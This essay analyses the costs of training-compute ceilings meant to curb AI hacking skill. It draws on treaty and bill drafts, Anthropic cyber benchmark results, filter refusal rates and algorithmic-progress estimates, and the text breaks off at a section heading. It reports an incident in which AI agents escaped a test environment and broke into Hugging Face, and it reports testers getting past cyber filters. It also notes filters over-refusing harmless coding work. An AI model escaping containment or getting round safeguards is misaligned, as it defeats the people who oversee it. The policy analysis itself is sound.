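# The economic cost of limiting AI coding ability to contain cyber attacks

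## The proposal, and what would count as its cost

A training-compute ceiling is a legal or treaty limit on the number of calculations a developer may use to train one AI model. Researchers and legislators have drafted such limits mainly because they fear that humans could lose control of AI. A ceiling could also serve the narrower aim of stopping AI models from getting better at breaking into computers. But finding security flaws is largely a programming skill, and programming is the work that AI companies sell most successfully.

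In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small company runs a website where customers upload photographs, and the program that reads them sometimes crashes. A programmer gives the problem to a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and tests code over many steps with little human input. The agent reads the source code and finds the cause. Each photograph file begins with a number giving its size, and the program uses that number, without checking it, to decide how much memory to set aside. When the number is too small, the rest of the photograph overwrites adjacent memory. To confirm the diagnosis, the agent makes a deliberately faulty photograph file, which crashes the program. The agent then adds a line of code that checks the number, and the crash goes away.

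The company can use the faulty photograph as a test, but an attacker can also use it to break in, because the website accepts photographs from anyone. An attacker with a copy of the program could get the same file by giving the same agent nearly the same instruction (find out why this crashes).

Security specialists split the attacker's work into two stages. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw that an attacker could use, which in this case ends with the crash. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Here the attacker would have to choose the spilled bytes so that the program runs the attacker's own instructions instead of crashing, and get past defenses such as the operating system's shuffling of memory locations. The company's repair depends on discovery and hardly at all on exploit development, so a developer might hope to sell the first skill and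 withhold the second. How far that is possible is an empirical question. A ceiling on training does not separate the two skills, since it limits the whole model.

### What a ceiling counts

A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them by repeated calculation until the model does its tasks well. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. One H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs just under 10^15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) operations a second at full speed. It would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations.

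Compute matters because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, keeps lowering the FLOP that a given skill requires, and a ceiling set only in FLOP does not address this.

Lawmakers could instead ban the dangerous ability itself. A lawyer objects to that approach in the forum post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the board). The lawyer argues that regulation has to act before the harm occurs and so needs a clear threshold, much as nuclear treaties banned concrete steps on the way to a weapon. A FLOP count provides such a threshold, because an inspector can estimate it from the chips and the time while training is still going on. The campaign group ControlAI prefers to target superintelligence directly.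 It argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that bans on new data centers restrict only one input to superintelligence and leave other routes open. Some of the same criticism applies to a training ceiling, which limits only one of the ingredients of hacking skill.

### What the drafts would limit, and why

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would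 be unrestricted. Existing models could stay in use, but their owners could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of training to each.

The treaty's definition of training covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data, and the later stages in which developers train it on particular kinds of task. If it covered only pre-training, a company could keep training an old model in programming indefinitely. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. This rule is meant to make an illegal run on unmonitored chips too slow to be worth trying, since 16 H100s at full speed would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

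The treaty's ceiling is low enough to prohibit training new models at the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, which were near the frontier in 2025 but not at it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them.

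Cyber attacks had little to do with the choice of number. The treaty's main purpose is to prevent AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and the authors chose a conservative figure because nobody knows how much training would produce such an AI. They list large-scale cyber attacks among the lesser risks, which humanity could probably survive, and count protection against misuse as a side benefit of halting. They return to cyber attacks only once, to answer the suggestion that society could simply build better defenses. They reply that defenders may eventually secure all critical systems, but that AI able to attack those systems will probably arrive first.

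The treaty proposed in the same paper is meant to prevent some of the coding ability that it would forgo. Scher and colleagues cite the growing length of the software tasks that AI can finish as a sign that these systems are getting better at pursuing goals, and they want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, much of which is programming. Their exemption for safe, specialized uses, such as self-driving cars, would probably not cover coding agents, because the leading agents run on general-purpose models.

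In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gave its purpose as stopping the industry from building "machines humans cannot control". As Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop at once and resume only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. That threshold is only two to two and a half times the compute of the two open-weight models above, and it is temporary. After the pause, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced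 system, which is closer to licensing than to a fixed ceiling.

Besides the pause, the Act bans any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article hostile to the bill, lists two of them, getting around restrictions to hack into computers and being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. None of these five traits is coding skill as such, but the research trait comes close, since an agent good enough to do most of a laboratory's programming arguably speeds up its research.

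The sponsors clearly had cyber attacks in mind. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders' announcement referred to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes that the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including unauthorized cyber attacks. Developers would have to remove a model's hacking ability while keeping its other abilities, which the photograph bug suggests is difficult.

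Neither the MIRI treaty nor the Sanders–Casar bill bases its compute limit on cyber offense. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, uses a compute threshold to require testing instead of to limit training. The Department of Energy would run the testing program for advanced AI. The threshold is 10^26 operations, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket, and training a system above it would remain legal. The bill counts threats to critical infrastructure as "adverse AI incidents," so the testing could cover cyber attacks, but they do not determine the threshold. Anyone who wants a compute ceiling for cyber security would have to work out a new number.

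### Rollback, freeze, or room to grow

The cost of a ceiling depends heavily on where it is set relative to the frontier, the highest general capability any model has reached at a given time.

A rollback sets the ceiling below today's frontier and withdraws the models that exceed it, so programmers would lose tools they already use. It is the only kind of ceiling that would remove hacking ability AI already has, and it would do so only for models that a company runs on its own computers, because nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

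A freeze keeps existing models in use but bars training any model with more compute than today's frontier models. Programmers lose the improvements that larger training runs would have brought. Attackers who already have access to today's models also keep that access.

A ceiling above the frontier, say at ten times the compute of the largest existing model, costs nothing at first because developers go on as before until they reach it. From then on, its effects resemble those of a freeze that started late. Such a ceiling also allows AI models' hacking skill to increase further, by an amount nobody can state in advance.

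The actual drafts do not fit neatly into these types. The MIRI treaty sets its threshold at 10^24 FLOP, which is low enough for a rollback because it is well below the frontier, but it lets existing models stay in use. A programmer with a coding agent would experience it as a strict freeze, because the treaty also restricts research into better training methods. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill looks like a freeze too, but the bill's ban on precursor traits could make it a rollback. The ban covers possessing and deploying a system as well as developing one, and the sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories have already built, which is compatible with Casar's statement that it would not pause all AI systems.

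Setting a ceiling "at today's frontier" is hard because developers often keep their training compute secret. Scher and colleagues point out that confident public estimates exist for only some models.

### Value foregone

The cost of a ceiling on AI coding ability is the benefit people would have had without it, minus the benefit they have with it. AI companies' sales, the most visible figure in this area, do not measure this difference.

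Suppose that 100 small firms each pay $1,000 a year for a coding agent. The agent does work worth $5,000 a year to each firm, and supplying each firm costs the seller $600 a year in chips and electricity. Without a ceiling, a better agent would arrive next year. It would do work worth $9,000 a year to each firm, sell for $1,500 and cost $900 to supply. The value created each year is what the work is worth minus what it costs to supply, and the price only determines how buyer and seller divide that value.

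| Next year, all 100 firms | Seller's revenue | Value created | Revenue lost | Value foregone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | $150,000 | $810,000 | – | – |
| Ceiling above the frontier, with room for the better agent | $150,000 | $810,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Freeze | $100,000 | $440,000 | $50,000 | $370,000 |
| Rollback, with no weaker agent to fall back on | $0 | $0 | $150,000 | $810,000 |

Under the freeze, the seller loses $50,000 in revenue, but the total value lost is $370,000, more than seven times as much. The firms lose $350,000 of this in consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its buyers beyond what they pay for it. The other $20,000 is the seller's lost profit.

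If a rival brings out an equally good new agent and competition pushes the price down to $1,000, revenue is $100,000 with or without the freeze. Judged by sales alone, the freeze would appear to cost nothing, but the value forgone is still $370,000.

Counting the industry's whole revenue as the cost of a freeze is another mistake, because those sales would continue. In the example, the old agent still brings in its $100,000. Headline figures can also mislead because AI companies tend to announce run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $100 million in its latest month can announce a run-rate of $1.2 billion even if it earned far less over the past year.

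The example also leaves out how the firms would adjust. Under a rollback they would hire people or use a weaker model that the law still allowed, so $810,000 is the most that the firms and the seller could lose together ($750,000 for the firms and $60,000 in profit for the seller). The example counts only ordinary programming work. The better agent might have found and repaired the photograph flaw before anyone abused it, or it might have found the flaw for a burglar. The effect of a freeze on security could therefore add to its cost or offset part of it.

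## How closely hacking skill follows coding skill

A compute ceiling can contain hacking only if hacking skill grows out of the general ability that larger training runs produce. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that it does. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so much better at attacking software than earlier models that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes the company describing this skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The same gains made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks.

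Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source programs from descriptions of them. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of the flaws, against 67% for Opus 4.6. The difference was wider in exploit development. Opus 4.6 turned known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, but it kept its lead when Anthropic removed them.

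The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Its evidence includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which reached a similar level to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. Similar results from two companies suggest a common cause, but the cause could also be that both had begun to train their models on attacks.

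### A rival explanation

The scores are also consistent with Anthropic having trained the model directly on attacks. This is conjecture, and it contradicts the company's own statement, but the mechanism is plausible. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The method works best when a computer can check success automatically. Attacks suit it well because checking that a break-in worked is much easier than carrying one out, and there is an enormous supply of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic had already built the closed test environments this requires, since it trains its coding agents in much the same way.

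Mythos Preview improved most in hacking, a good deal in programming and less in most other areas. More pre-training tends to improve many skills modestly, so a much larger gain in one skill suggests targeted training in that skill.

If Anthropic is right, a ceiling would hold back hacking skill, but only by holding back coding skill. If the rival account is right, hacking skill is limited mainly by the supply of good practice tasks, and training on them takes far less compute than building a new frontier model. A developer could then take a model already under the ceiling, or an open-weight model, and train it to attack. Programmers would lose better tools while attackers went on improving. A ceiling would hinder this only if it also counted later training, as MIRI's draft treaty does, and a ban on attack training might work as well with much less harm to programmers.

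Both accounts can be partly true. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and a model that cannot read and write code well will never break into anything by trial and error. Coding skill may let a model learn from practice attacks, and that practice may then improve its hacking beyond what coding skill alone would have.

### Models that Anthropic did not train to hack

A model that codes as well as the Mythos models but has had no training on attacks would help to distinguish between the two accounts. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, comes close. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic as saying it intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes the model as the new leader in coding and knowledge work but says it trails Mythos 5, the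 June 2026 successor to Mythos Preview, on cyber security.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the testing and safety report published with the model, gives these figures. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses real repair jobs from actively maintained software, Opus 5 scored 79.2%, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the publicly available version of Mythos 5, the same model with filters that block dangerous requests. Of the six software tests in Anthropic's summary, Opus 5 led three, came within a point of the leader on two, and was about four points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the sixth.

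Anthropic measured hacking in several ways. In its OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and no hint about where a flaw might be. Crashing the program through a memory error counts as finding a flaw, and the top score requires taking control of the program. In ExploitBench, the model is given 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and is graded on how far it gets towards a complete exploit. The Firefox test is a standardized version of the task that Opus 4.6 had nearly always failed. Anthropic ran all of these tests with its filters off. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 reports the same tests on that model.

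| Model | Coding: SWE-bench Pro | OSS-Fuzz: targets with a flaw found | OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | Firefox: full exploits in 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 38.5% or 61.5% (see below) | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| Opus 5 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 4 | 99 | 131 |
| Mythos 5 | 80% (as Fable 5) | 80.0% | 13 | 132 | 221 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 78.7% | 17 | 222 | 245 |

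Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities without being trained specifically for it, as one would expect if the task is mostly careful reading of code. Opus 5 was well behind at developing exploits, with 4 full exploits to Mythos 5's 13 on OSS-Fuzz and 99 to 132 on ExploitBench.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes the gap in exploit development as a deliberate outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the April statement. If Mythos Preview became good at exploits without any security training, then leaving out such training cannot explain Opus 5's weaker results, unless Anthropic trained Mythos 5 differently. General ability does not explain the gap either. On Anthropic's index of overall capability, which combines many test results, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, a difference well inside the margin of error.

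Stamina may be the missing factor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) claims that the model's lead over other Claude models grows as tasks get longer and more complex, and building an exploit is a long task. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* cites a result that fits this explanation. On ExploitGym, a test with 869 real flaws, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per flaw but fell behind when each had six. Buyers of coding agents also want persistence over many hours, so a developer could not easily hold it back. Targeted training on attacks would explain the gap equally well, and the published scores don't show which explanation is right.

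The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is cleaner in one respect, because Anthropic kept attack tasks out of the training of both. Coding improved by ten points on SWE-bench Pro, while full exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on the Firefox test. Counting only complete exploits exaggerates the change, because a model gets no credit until the last step. ExploitBench also counts how many of 16 stages a model reaches, and that average rose from 5.6 to 10.1. Even so, Opus 5 finished an exploit in about a quarter of its runs without being trained to, while Opus 4.8 almost never finished one. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's account, and the strongest evidence against the idea that developers can contain the skill by declining to train it.

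How much discovery improved over that step is less certain. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that Opus 4.8 found flaws in 38.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives 61.5%, drawing on the system card for Mythos 5. The two figures add up to exactly 100, so one of them probably counts the failures. Either way, discovery improved, by 18 points or by 41. It then levelled off, with the three latest models in the table within 1.5 points of each other, though that may only be because scores were already near the test's maximum.

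AISI's results make the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 look smaller than Anthropic's own tests do. An early version of Opus 5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts, about as often as Mythos 5. On a harder network with basic defenses, it got one step further than any earlier model, though its average attempt ended sooner. AISI judged the models similarly capable of attacking small, poorly protected networks that they had already entered. Nobody was actively defending the test networks, so the results do not apply to a well-run company.

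The gap was also short-lived. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, shows that model matching or beating Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test the company reported. If Anthropic kept attack tasks out of its training as before, two more months of general progress closed the gap, and a rule against attack training would have delayed these skills by a few months at best. If Anthropic dropped the restriction, the result shows that a developer can close such a gap quickly when it wants to. A rule might then have delayed these skills for longer, but only if inspectors could tell what a company trains its models on.

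### Trying to take the skill out

Leaving attack tasks out of training is a mild measure. Anthropic experimented with a stronger one in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026 shortly after Mythos Preview. During training, it tried to reduce the model's cyber skill while keeping its other skills. The bill from Sanders and Casar, which calls for removing dangerous capabilities, assumes that something like this is possible.

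The scores do not show clearly whether the attempt to selectively reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability worked. Opus 4.7 was much weaker than Mythos Preview at hacking, but techyes' *Anthropic claude opus 4 7 cybersecurity* quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos Preview had higher results "on every relevant evaluation", so the gap may not be specific to hacking. Opus 4.7 was also behind in programming. On one of Anthropic's internal programming tasks, writing a new compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run), it passed 70.4% of the difficult checks. Mythos 5 later passed 85.3% and Opus 5 passed 80.9%.

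Opus 4.7 is more usefully compared with the model before it, Opus 4.6, but the Opus 4.6 score has been revised. Anthropic reported 67% on CyberGym for Opus 4.6 when it announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI later raised that figure to 74%, following a note in the system card for Opus 4.7. The score rose seven points with no change to the model, and a revision of that size could easily hide a modest reduction in Opus 4.7's hacking skill. The revision also cuts Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 from 16 points to about 9.

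Anthropic combined the reduction with new cyber safeguards. It said it would test them first on Opus 4.7, and it kept them in later models. As the photograph bug suggested, finding vulnerabilities is probably the harder skill to remove selectively, because repairing software depends on it.

### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Whether Mythos Preview was an outlier or part of a trend matters for a ceiling. Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen cyber tests into a single index so that it could compare models that had not all taken the same tests. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to older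 tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. AISI also called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The trend was already steep enough that a model with Mythos Preview's skill would have arrived by late 2026 without the jump, seven months later than it did. Seven months is a short time for a policy meant to last, so a freeze would have to stop the trend.

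Mythos Preview was also ahead of trend in general capability. Anthropic's index of overall capability had been rising steadily, and with this model the rate of improvement went up by a factor of between 1.9 and 4.3, depending on where the break is placed. The general and cyber indexes jumped at the same model, which weakly supports the view that hacking skill rose along with everything else. The support is weak because Anthropic had few tests hard enough to measure the model properly, and the margin of error was wide. By September the company had concluded that the jump was a one-time shift, after which progress continued at the old pace. It attributes the jump to specific advances by its human researchers, which it has not described publicly. If those were advances in method, a limit measured in FLOP would have targeted the wrong thing.

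Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploit development, and Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview had changed anything about finding flaws. Companies that used the model reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had also given them up to $100 million in free use, so the extra searching may account for much of the increase. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of the program curl had already checked it with several AI tools, which made it a sort of controlled test. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

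Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. These gains help defenders with limited staff. They also help attackers, but less, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

The discovery skill that Epoch AI describes is already in models that a freeze would leave in use, some of them open-weight. A freeze could still limit the growth of exploit development, the skill that improved fastest, but a limit on training cannot target that skill alone. Anthropic security researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and to join them into complete attacks.

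### What filters cost instead

Since June 2026 Anthropic has separated access to hacking skill from access to coding skill by offering one model with two sets of permissions. Approved defenders get Mythos 5, and everyone else gets Fable 5, which has filters for risky requests. One detector screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. After a block in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests but keeps most of its advantage on other tasks.

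The filters burden people whose harmless work looks dangerous. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports user complaints that the filters made Fable 5 less useful for many tasks, particularly in coding and cyber security.

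The best public measurement comes from FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard technical tasks that models work through on the command line. Each task can take hundreds of calls, which are single requests to the model. Fable 5's filters refused 42% of its calls, affecting 26% of its attempts at the tasks. Opus 5's filters refused 5% of its calls, affecting 4% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no filters.

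The 42% figure overstates how much cyber filters hinder an ordinary programmer. FrontierBench leans towards science and engineering, including computational biology and making AI chips run faster, and Fable 5's filters cover biology, chemistry and the development of frontier AI models as well as hacking. Some of the refusals probably had nothing to do with cyber security. The fall from 42% to 5% is also not purely an improvement in cyber filtering, because Opus 5 did not have all of Fable 5's extra biology safeguards. One change was specific to hacking, though. Opus 5 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but still blocks searches in the compiled version, which companies usually ship. Anthropic reasons that attackers are more likely than defenders to have only the compiled version.

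In Anthropic's own runs, Fable 5 scored 33.7% on FrontierBench, Opus 5 scored 44.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7%. A rough estimate of the useful work lost to refusals assumes that attempts in which a filter intervened scored Opus 4.8's average, and that without filters they would have scored the same as the other attempts. Fable 5 would then have scored about 39% without filters, so the filters lowered its score by about five points. The same arithmetic gives about one point for Opus 5. A ceiling that had stopped Anthropic at Opus 4.8 would have lowered the score available to users by about 26 points, from 44.4% to 18.7%. These are points on one test, not dollars, and the estimate for Fable 5 would be too low if the filters intervened more often on tasks it does especially well. The filters' effect would still be much smaller than the ceiling's even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

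Filters are also getting less intrusive, though not steadily. Fable 5.1, from September 2026, adopted Opus 5's rule on source code and blocked much less defensive work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic temporarily widened the safety margin again for Opus 5.5 because the model was more capable, accepting more false alarms. Customers who do security work professionally can apply for an exemption.

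Unlike filters, a ceiling on a model's coding ability cannot be bypassed with clever prompts. Anthropic describes breaking its filters as extremely difficult but possible. Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on Opus 5's filters and completed one of the forbidden tasks, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work on the others. In about 74 hours against Fable 5.1, they obtained a working exploit in four sessions, each time only with the help of a second, weaker model that did the critical part. A determined government agency would have more time than these testers did.

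The filters are also designed to leave finding vulnerabilities largely unrestricted. An attacker with the photograph website's source code would trigger Opus 5's filter only by asking for a working attack. Filters also can't prevent misuse of open-weight models, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its filters.

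## What a training ceiling would stop and what would keep improving

How much a coding agent helps a programmer depends on how much compute went into training the model, how well the developer used that compute, how much compute the model gets while it works, what tools it has, and whether the programmer uses it. A training ceiling directly limits only the training compute.

### The main training run and later training

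A ceiling works best on pre-training, which uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, so an inspector can count them. But later stages of training now matter too. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on the later stages, using a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A ceiling set at GPT-4.5's compute would have allowed GPT-5.

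Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, which the MIRI treaty also counts. If practice on attacks needs as little compute as some suspect, even the 10^23 FLOP that the treaty lets owners add to an existing model could keep improving its hacking skill. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, cites an estimate that the first models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute.

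Those gains came while reinforcement learning used little compute. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* discusses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It predicts that coding progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A ceiling that counts all training compute would then limit coding ability more than it would have in 2025.

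### How better methods erode a ceiling

Researchers describe algorithmic progress in terms of effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a better method doubles efficiency, a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10^24. The gain may come from better model design or from better training data, which Ho thinks probably accounts for much of it.

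Estimates of the speed vary widely. Two of the studies Ho collected found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Ho's own 2025 study found sixfold, or twentyfold with a different statistical method. Ho's best guess, counting later training as well, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide partly because developers keep their training compute secret.

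Other approaches give figures at both ends of the range. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, took the falling cost of running open-weight models and divided out the part due to cheaper chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that this left an improvement of about threefold a year, and also cites a guess of fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. However, the Gundlach study measured the compute for running models, while a ceiling limits the compute for training them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the model that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. It found that the compute needed fell about sixtyfold a year with one weighting of the results and sixteenfold at the median.

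Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year, near the low end of estimates, and a law caps training runs at the MIRI treaty's 10^24 FLOP without restricting research. After one year, a legal run would produce a model that takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train today. After two years the equivalent would be 9 × 10^24, and after three years 27 × 10^24. A legal run could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months and gpt-oss-120B after about 18.

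Capability grows roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so a model with 27 times the effective compute is much less than 27 times as good. The ceiling's effect is better measured against the progress developers would have made without it. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. If training runs would also have grown fourfold a year without a ceiling, effective compute would have grown twelvefold a year, compared with threefold under the ceiling. Progress under the ceiling would then run at 44% of the normal pace, because log 3 is 44% of log 12, and three years would bring about 16 months of ordinary progress. With Ho's tenfold figure in place of threefold, they would bring about 22 months, and with a twofold figure, 12.

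Legislators could lower the ceiling over time to offset better training methods. The table shows the effective compute of the largest legal training run as a multiple of the starting ceiling.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Ceiling | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Fixed | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Threefold | Fixed | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Tenfold | Fixed | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
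| Threefold | Halved every year | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Threefold | Cut to a third every year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tenfold | Cut to a third every year | 3.3 | 11 | 37 |

Cutting the training ceiling to a third of its level every year would exactly cancel threefold annual progress, but nobody knows the rate of progress well enough to set such a schedule in advance. If the true rate is tenfold, effective compute would still grow 37-fold in three years under the same schedule.

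A falling ceiling is also harder to enforce. If the MIRI treaty's ceiling were cut to a third of its level three times, it would be about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The 16 H100 chips that the treaty leaves unmonitored could reach that in 27 days, compared with two years for the original ceiling. To keep an illegal run as slow as before, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall to less than one H100.

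### Which estimate applies

The highest estimates mostly measure catching up to existing models, which is easier than advancing the frontier. A developer can catch up through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example that Ho cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute BERT used. If a ceiling is set at the frontier, there is no stronger model to distill from, so the lower estimates are the better guide.

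If existing models stay in use, as they would under the MIRI treaty, new models trained under a ceiling far below the frontier would first have to catch up with them. If the best existing model took 100 times the compute that the ceiling allows, new legal models would need a little over four years to match it at threefold progress a year. At MIRI's sixteenfold they would need 20 months, and at sixtyfold less than 14. The treaty's restrictions on research and training methods therefore matter as much as its FLOP limit.

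A ceiling may also slow algorithmic progress, because some methods bring gains only in large runs. In an experiment Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper behind this experiment argues that a handful of such methods account for the vast majority of apparent progress in pre-training, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI, likewise found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

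If that is right, researchers under a ceiling would miss the methods that only larger runs reveal, and progress might fall well below threefold a year. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolated to 10^23. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and better data probably explains that more easily than scale does.

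AI models now do a good deal of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can do little to check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

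If methods improve threefold a year, doubling the speed of progress would make that ninefold, and the AI researchers could keep working during a freeze. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up without a compute shortage rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research. A shortage could still appear later, and Davidson thinks methods might improve much more slowly if training runs could not grow. Threefold a year seems a reasonable middle assumption for a freeze at the frontier, but I would not be surprised by twofold or tenfold.

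### Gains that need no training

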